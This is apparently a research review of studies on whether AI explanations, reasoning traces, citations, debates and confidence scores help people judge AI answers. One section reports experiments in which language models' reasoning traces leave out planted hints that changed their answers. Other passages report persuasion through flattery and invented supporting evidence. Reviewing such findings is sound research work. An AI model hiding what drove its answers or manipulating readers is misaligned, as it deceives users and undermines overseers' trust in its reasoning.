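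The evidence on reliance is limited. Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew reported in 2023 that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21 percent compared with highlighted features when people assessed how well stroke patients moved. Their study included seven therapists and ten other people, and both groups still relied too much on wrong AI answers. Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals was close to zero with a wide interval, so it is inconclusive.

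The smallest change that flips a label may also be the wrong one to show people. Ford and Keane cite a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues, who asked people to explain misclassified images by editing them. People made larger changes than the software would have, and made the images look more like a typical member of the correct class.

A contrastive explanation can address the mistake a person is likely to make. In a 2024 experiment with 628 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had software predict which option a person would choose unaided, then explain why the AI's choice was better. People who saw these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI, so the benefit was in learning the task. When the AI is wrong and the person would have been right, this kind of explanation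 gives the person reasons to reject the right answer.

### Learning where a system fails

People who use an AI system repeatedly form a mental model of it, which includes a sense of when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, represents this sense as a function m(x) that assigns each case x to "trust" or "don't trust". If the function assigned "don't trust" to exactly the cases the AI gets wrong, the person would rely on the AI perfectly without any explanation of individual answers.

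How accurately people can learn where an AI fails depends on the simplicity of its error boundary, which is Bansal and colleagues' term for the conditions under which it fails. People can quickly learn that an AI fails on every blurred photograph, but not that it fails on some blurred photographs of small moles on older patients. In another 2019 study, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes, the same group watched 25 people work with a simulated AI. People formed better mental models of the AI when cases had fewer features, when errors were less random and when the boundary was simpler.

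*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report from DARPA's explainable AI program, describes what people can do once they know where an AI fails. Researchers planted failures in an AI that fought battles in a strategy game. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this knew when to switch the AI off, and some moved their own units to lure enemies out of that corner so they could keep using the AI. The report suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one whose failures are hard to predict.

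Users' knowledge of where a model fails goes out of date when developers update the model. Suppose an AI is right on all 80 sharp photographs in a set of 100 and wrong on all 20 blurred ones. A doctor who has learned this accepts its answers on the sharp photographs and judges the blurred ones unaided, getting 70 percent of those right. Together they are right on 94. An update then corrects the AI's answers on all the blurred photographs but introduces 15 errors on sharp ones, raising its own accuracy to 85 percent. If the doctor carries on as before, together they are right on only 79. The new version is correct on 65 of the 80 cases that the old one got right, a compatibility of 81 percent. Bansal and colleagues argue that developers should keep compatibility high as well as improving accuracy, so that users' expectations still hold.

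Designers can teach users where a model fails rather than leave them to discover it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds groups of similar cases in which people have relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model writes a description of each group, and the software refines it by contrasting cases inside the group with cases outside. New users then study these rules in a short training stage called onboarding. A rule might be to check the AI's answer themselves when a street scene is dark. In experiments on finding objects in images and answering questions, Mozannar and colleagues found that the method can make people and AI more accurate together.

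With onboarding, people have to remember the rules and notice when one applies. A display can remove that need by reporting how often the AI was right on past cases like the current one. In an experiment described in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), 272 people received one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Stating its performance on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

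An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help people pick out the wrong answers. An accuracy figure for similar cases can be low for exactly those answers, as it was in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The participants who decided better did not report understanding the system any better.

Showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases requires a record of their true outcomes and a measure of similarity that groups together the cases on which the AI fails. The accuracy figure is also imprecise when there are few similar cases. If the AI was right on 14 of 20, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. For a case unlike any before it, there is no record to show.

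## Do a language model's stated reasons and cited sources help people judge its answers?

A language model can give reasons for any answer, even when there is no record of how accurate it was on similar questions. Most experiments find that these reasons make people accept more answers without clearly helping them reject the wrong ones. Cited sources help more, but many people never open them.

The support that accompanies an answer comes in several forms:

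- A rationale written after the answer argues for a conclusion the model has already reached.
- A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can therefore influence it.
- A summary of a trace is a shorter version that may leave steps out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of full traces, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).
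- A citation points to a document that the model didn't write, so a reader can check the answer against something independent.

### Rationales

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, each with an answer from a made-up AI assistant. Each answer was right or wrong, came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

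| Share of people who agreed with the AI | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (d') | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The first two values of d' are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers look more plausible than the right ones. The calculation also counts every answer that matches the AI's as an acceptance, so only the differences between columns mean much.

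Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI by 11 percentage points when it was right and by about five when it was wrong. People's confidence also rose, from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

Some explanations contained evidence against the answer they supported. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally in explanations for only three of the 12 questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

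Making a rationale more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. People saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though everyone saw the correct answer after each decision and could have learned how far to trust the explanations.

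People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had no such effect and made people slower to decide. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The law school rationales that helped people in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues differed in that they commented on every answer option.

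### Reasoning traces and summaries

A trace might help more than a rationale because it can include doubts and false starts. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people would still use their own information after reading an AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

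For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, people also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two in determining whether the candidate was a good hire. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw either a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

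| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group used the extra rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning used it less. They also agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than the group that saw no reasoning. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to agreement.

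The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because some of the shortfall comes from a higher starting point rather than worse decisions later. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was better at the task than people were. The researchers had also edited the model's reasoning into lines of argument that all led to its recommendation. An unedited trace might have given people more reason for doubt.

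Palod and colleagues did use unedited traces, which came from the model DeepSeek R1. High school graduates judged the model's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The table leaves out a group that saw arguments on both sides.

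| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Rationale written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and rationales increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for traces, since people accepted wrong answers as often with a trace as with no trace or rationale. If anything, people with traces were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 decisions, and a simple statistical test suggests that even the largest apparent improvement could be due to chance.

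People found the rationales most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. They found the full traces least helpful, although these were the only text that DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer. People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent when they didn't, but they judged answers correctly more often when they didn't (67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent). A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidier summary could remove.

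### Which mistakes readers notice

Readers spot contradictions in a chain of reasoning much more easily than missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI verdict on whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each verdict came with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had planted an error in most of the chains. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

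| Reasoning | People who reported an error | d' compared with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Containing a contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, which appear in the text, because the reader has to know what the argument needs. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without planted errors, missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the reasoning chains. Not all of these gaps are serious, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention.

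People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who read sound reasoning. Those who noticed one agreed less, but they may have read more critically because they already disagreed. Because moral questions often have no settled answer, the study measures how well people find flaws in reasoning, not how well they reject wrong answers.

Confident wording, such as "without doubt", lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47 to 40.5 percent. These averages seem to include both sound and flawed chains of reasoning, so the wording may have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

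The layout of a model's reasoning may also affect how well people spot its errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems and showed them to 50 people in six formats. People located 95.5 percent of the errors in step-by-step reasoning, but 57.1 percent when the model wrote a plan before carrying it out. They also wrongly reported errors in 7.7 percent of correct step-by-step solutions and 19.2 percent of correct planned ones. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format (26 percent) than the step-by-step format (22 percent).

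The percentages imply that each of these two formats had only about 20 flawed solutions, and the difference in false alarms could come from as few as three judgments. The formats also differed in length and wording. As in the study by Park and colleagues, the researchers asked people to look for errors. Someone reading an AI's answer for ordinary purposes would probably find fewer.

### Whether a trace reports what drove the answer

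A trace can contain no visible mistake and still leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Faithfulness is then

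(switches to the hinted answer where the trace credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If a model switches its answer 100 times and its traces cite the hint as a reason in 25 of those cases, its faithfulness is 25 percent. Some answers change by chance when a model gets the same question twice, so careful versions of the test correct for this.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested two kinds of hint on GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. One was an answer suggested by the user, and the other was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Both hints led the models to choose wrong answers and write plausible arguments for them. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent when the user suggested an answer, and by considerably less with the worked examples. The researchers read 426 explanations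 for hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

Those models reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to. In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

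*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a broader test of 11 models, run in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' responses mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2 percent for GPT-5.2, 7 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

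These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, not just those in which the hint changed the answer. A model that ignores a hint can give a faithful account of its reasoning without mentioning it. Mehta also identified mentions by searching for words and phrases, including some as common as "notice" and "note that", which could have inflated the count. The test was run too early to cover the models released during 2026.

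When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time. But they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. When asked in a follow-up question whether they had noticed any hints, models said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the false reports show that models readily report hints that aren't there when a prompt suggests there might be some, so the follow-up answers are weak evidence of what they had noticed earlier.

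Simple hints may also make traces look less informative than they are, because a model can copy a hinted letter without writing anything about it. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that traces reveal much more when the hint is too complex for the model to use without working through it in writing.

A trace's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it helps a reader find a mistake. In an illustration by Mehta, a model has to add 15 and 27, and a planted tag gives the answer as 40. The trace reads "15 + 27 = 40" and is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the tag, but anyone who checks the sum can see that the answer is wrong. A faithful trace might state that a model chose answer B because the user believed it. This gives the reader a reason for doubt but doesn't show whether B is correct.

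Fok and Weld's point that faithfulness matters little for a single decision therefore applies to traces too. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave in other cases, such as an employer who needs to know whether its recommendations depend on applicants' race. The hint tests had no human readers, and the experiments with planted errors did not measure faithfulness, so neither shows whether people judge answers better when traces are more faithful.

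### Citations and whether people open them

A citation lets people check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an answer raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, whereas adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When answers came with both explanations and sources, as they do in many AI products, people accepted wrong answers 76.9 percent of the time, almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

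People opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click and more likely to be right, so opening the source may not account for the whole difference.

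Sources also seem to reassure people who don't read them. Some participants wrote that answers with sources felt more credible, and sources made people more confident even when the answer was wrong. In this experiment, the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate. If people trust bad citations just as much, sources could make overreliance worse.

A bad citation may point to a document that doesn't exist or to a real one that doesn't support the claim. A 2023 case study by Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane found invented medical references in ChatGPT's answers. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. These figures are too old to describe current products. A reader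 can often discover an invented reference by clicking on it, but has to read a real document to find out whether it supports the claim.

People look at evidence much more often when it is beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents for each claim one click away on the same screen. About 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong, a d' of about 1.0.

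This is much better than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Participants in the fact-checking study chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so they could turn down a verdict without deciding that it was wrong. Everyone had the evidence, so the study also can't show how much the evidence helped.

It does test explanations for people who already have evidence. Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty. Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and d' was close to 1.0 in every group. Among people without explanations, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably worse at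 judging the verdicts.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) divided answers into separate claims and matched each one to evidence in the source papers. Its display marks unsupported claims and claims in the papers that the answer left out, so it could show readers the kind of gap that those in Park and colleagues' study usually missed. The researchers tested it with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person used the display for one draft and ordinary source citations for another.

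People trusted the AI less with the new display, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they did not edit the drafts significantly more. On a measure where 1 means leaving the text unchanged, the final versions scored 0.75 with the display and 0.73 with ordinary citations. People also found the display harder to use. The instructions suggested spending only about 20 minutes on each draft.

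Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behavior, in which people become warier of the AI but still rely on its text to avoid a demanding task. However, their measure only captures how many words people changed, not whether the changes were right. Someone who fixed the text by deleting a single unsupported claim would still score close to 1.

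## Do opposing arguments or follow-up questions help more than a single explanation?

People who see arguments for and against an AI's answer accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, with little sign that they get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Debates between two AI systems have done somewhat better, especially when judges could trust the evidence each side quoted. Conversation with an AI tends to make people more satisfied and easier to persuade, but few experiments show that it makes them more accurate.

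Because a language model can argue for almost any answer, its case is evidence only if right answers tend to get better cases than wrong ones. Suppose that persuasiveness follows a bell curve, and that the average case for a right answer is δ standard deviations more persuasive than the average case for a wrong one. If the AI is right half the time, someone who reads one case and applies the best possible threshold will judge correctly with probability

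Φ(δ/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. Someone who reads a separate case for each of two answers and picks the better one will be correct with probability

Φ(δ/√2).

If δ is 1, these are 69 and 76 percent. If δ is 0, both are 50 percent, and the second argument only adds reading.

When people compare two cases, they also don't have to decide how persuasive a single case must be before they believe it, a threshold they can easily set too low. And an opposing case may reveal a specific mistake in the first one, which raises δ.

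It is unclear how large δ is in practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones, but only with people who were already confident in their first answer.

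### Evidence in place of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that the problem starts when an AI gives a recommendation. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always states an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

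Miller calls software that works like Prudence evaluative AI. A dermatologist using it might ask about melanoma and learn that the irregular border counts for it and the small size against it, then ask the same about a harmless mole. The software would not label the lesion "malignant". Miller thinks this approach suits the way experts reason, which is to form a few hypotheses and look for evidence for and against each. It should also stop people from fixating on the machine's answer, because the machine doesn't give one. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

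Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using the weight of evidence, which is usually defined as

log [Pr(e | h) / Pr(e | not h)],

where h is the hypothesis and e a piece of evidence. If 60 percent of malignant moles and 20 percent of benign ones had a dark patch, the patch would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of malignancy. Evidence more common in benign moles would have a negative weight. In their experiments, people decided more accurately and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations, with a small increase in underreliance.

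The approach takes more effort to use, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence of what people would choose during a busy clinic.

### Fact-checking with one side or both

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared single explanations with opposing arguments in a study of 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and some saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, side by side.

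The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict. Both d' and c treat every judgment that matched this verdict as an acceptance, even in the three groups that never saw it, so only the differences between rows mean much.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
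| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided arguments raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when it was right, and sensitivity (d') hardly changed. One-sided explanations therefore produce more correct judgments whenever the AI is right more than 60 percent of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims. At that rate, accuracy with two-sided arguments works out to about 69 percent, compared with the 74 percent that Si and colleagues report for one-sided explanations and 73 percent for passages. However, passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

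In their written comments, people most often said they had chosen the stronger of the two arguments (42 percent). That works badly when a model invents evidence for the weaker side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it gave the true rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated "third" and cited Wikipedia.

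In another 27 percent of comments, people said both arguments reached the same conclusion, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to defend the false side even when instructed to. This was a useful clue to which side was true, but people would lose it if a model argued better for false claims.

### Two-sided arguments on hard science problems

Palod and colleagues also tested two-sided arguments in their study of hard entrance-exam problems. One group saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. The paper concludes that this was the only display that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People in this group accepted 67.7 percent of right answers and 46.9 percent of wrong ones, so

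d' = z(0.677) − z(0.469) = 0.46 + 0.08 = 0.54

c = −½ (0.46 − 0.08) = −0.19.

People who saw the full reasoning trace could tell right answers from wrong ones just as well as those who saw two-sided arguments (d' = 0.57). The main difference was that they were readier to accept answers of both kinds (c = −0.39). For people who saw only the answer, d' was 0.16, or 0.19 if calculated from the paper's pooled precision and recall, and c was −0.18. Two-sided arguments therefore look better than no explanation, but the gain in d' of roughly 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance.

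In the paper's own tests, too, the odds of a correct judgment were almost identical with traces and with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = .933). The paper reports significantly lower odds with the answer alone than with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.53 to 0.97). That interval is narrower than 192 judgments per group would normally produce. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives 0.50 to 1.11, and the paper's own interval for the 7.3-percentage-point difference in accuracy runs from −2.6 to 17.0.

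A published example suggests why arguments against an AI's answer might make people warier without informing them. The AI had solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer were errors a student might make, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half. The AI had made none of these errors, and a model could list similar ones against any answer.

### Debates with human judges

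In a debate, each side can also answer the other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue for different answers over several rounds, and a judge picks an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is correct in half of the cases, and the judge can ask it questions.

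In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters had the full text, and software marked each quotation that matched it exactly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and deliberately recruited about half its judges from people with a false belief about the topic.

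| Experiment | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The first result is the most impressive, since people who could read the stories scored only about 89 percent in earlier work. But the 21 judges had passed a training and selection stage and knew which quotations were genuine.

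In the COVID-19 study, debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. The advantage among skeptics was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. The debate group improved significantly (p = .028), but it started well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so people could improve just by abandoning a false belief and guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges, too few to show that an accuracy of 57.6 percent is better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other had no added benefit.

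Other experiments found no consistent benefit from debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported that AI judges with access to the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and when the judge can check their quotations. Without that check, a debater defending a false position can invent quotations. If both sides argue equally well, the judge can only guess.

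Making the AI more persuasive has opposite effects on accuracy in debate and in consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates, because it helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one. In consultancy it lowered accuracy, because it helped wrong advice more than right advice.

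In all three comparisons, the single adviser was wrong half the time, which makes debate look better than it would against a more accurate adviser. In the COVID-19 study, people reached the right answer about 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 percent of the time when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time, they would do better than people who watched a debate. Debate is therefore more useful when the AI is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong.

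### Conversations and questions

TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people ask a predictive model follow-up questions in ordinary language, such as which features mattered or what would change the prediction. In their evaluation, 73 percent of healthcare workers said they would use it over a point-and-click alternative. This result measures only preference, and the earlier meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that preferences can be a poor guide to whether people catch errors.

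In a 2025 study of reliance on AI, Gaole He and colleagues compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard that offered the same kinds of explanation. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. A version of the assistant that used a language model to hold the conversation made overreliance worse.

Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people can find out through conversation that an adviser is unreliable. Participants discussed five questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the wrong answer with some participants and always for the right answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent.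 Without that feedback, they trusted the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, a difference that was not significant.

Conversations were also much more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Being able to ask questions therefore did not protect people, but the model had instructions to persuade them that an ordinary assistant would not have.

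Questions from the AI can help if they make people think about the argument. In a 2023 experiment with 204 people, Valdemar Danry and colleagues turned explanations into questions, so that participants were asked whether a conclusion followed from its premise instead of being told that it didn't. Participants spotted flawed reasoning more accurately with the questions than with ordinary explanations. This is the clearest gain in accuracy from any of these interactive designs, but participants judged short statements whose flaw was already on the screen.

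AI assistants mostly ask questions to find out what the user wants. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied these clarifying questions with 180 people who made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendations. Two of the three responses each person received broke a stated requirement, such as being able to install the lock within a week. Anyone could see the error by comparing the response with the requirements, but only six of 21 people in a pilot study noticed one.

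People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the responses, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted responses unchanged, including ones with errors. They were more likely to miss an unmet requirement in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't. They seem to have assumed that because the assistant had followed their stated preference, the rest of that part was right too.

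## Do numeric confidence scores tell people when to rely on an AI system?

People follow an AI system more often when it displays high confidence than when it displays low confidence. Designers want this response, but it improves decisions only if answers with high scores are more likely to be right, and if people can do better than the AI when its confidence is low.

### Where the number comes from

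A classifier that labels moles computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If the raw scores are 2 for malignant and 0 for benign, the usual conversion gives

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88,

and the system displays 88 percent. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so it can supply the same kind of number for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In a long answer, those probabilities depend on the choice of words as well as on the claim.

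Developers can also ask a language model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten match, the score is 70 percent, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100 percent.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models, in a separate request after they had answered, to rate their confidence from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (total certainty). The models' reported confidence had more to do with how committed they were to an answer than with whether it was right.

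### Calibration is not enough

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a system labels 100 moles:

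| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is to divide all the raw scores by a single number, chosen using cases with known answers. For example, dividing raw scores of 2 and 0 by two lowers the displayed confidence from 88 to 73 percent. With two possible labels, this never changes how answers rank by confidence, so the displayed confidence matches accuracy more closely but is no better at identifying errors.

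A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding when to rely on an AI system. If a system is right on 80 of 100 moles and displays 80 percent every time, its calibration error is zero, but the score gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A second system might display 96 percent on 50 moles and get 48 of them right, then display 64 percent on the other 50 and get 32 right. It is also right on 80 moles with zero calibration error, but 18 of its 20 mistakes are in the low-scoring half. The usual measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the first system and 0.75 for the second.

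### When to accept the answer

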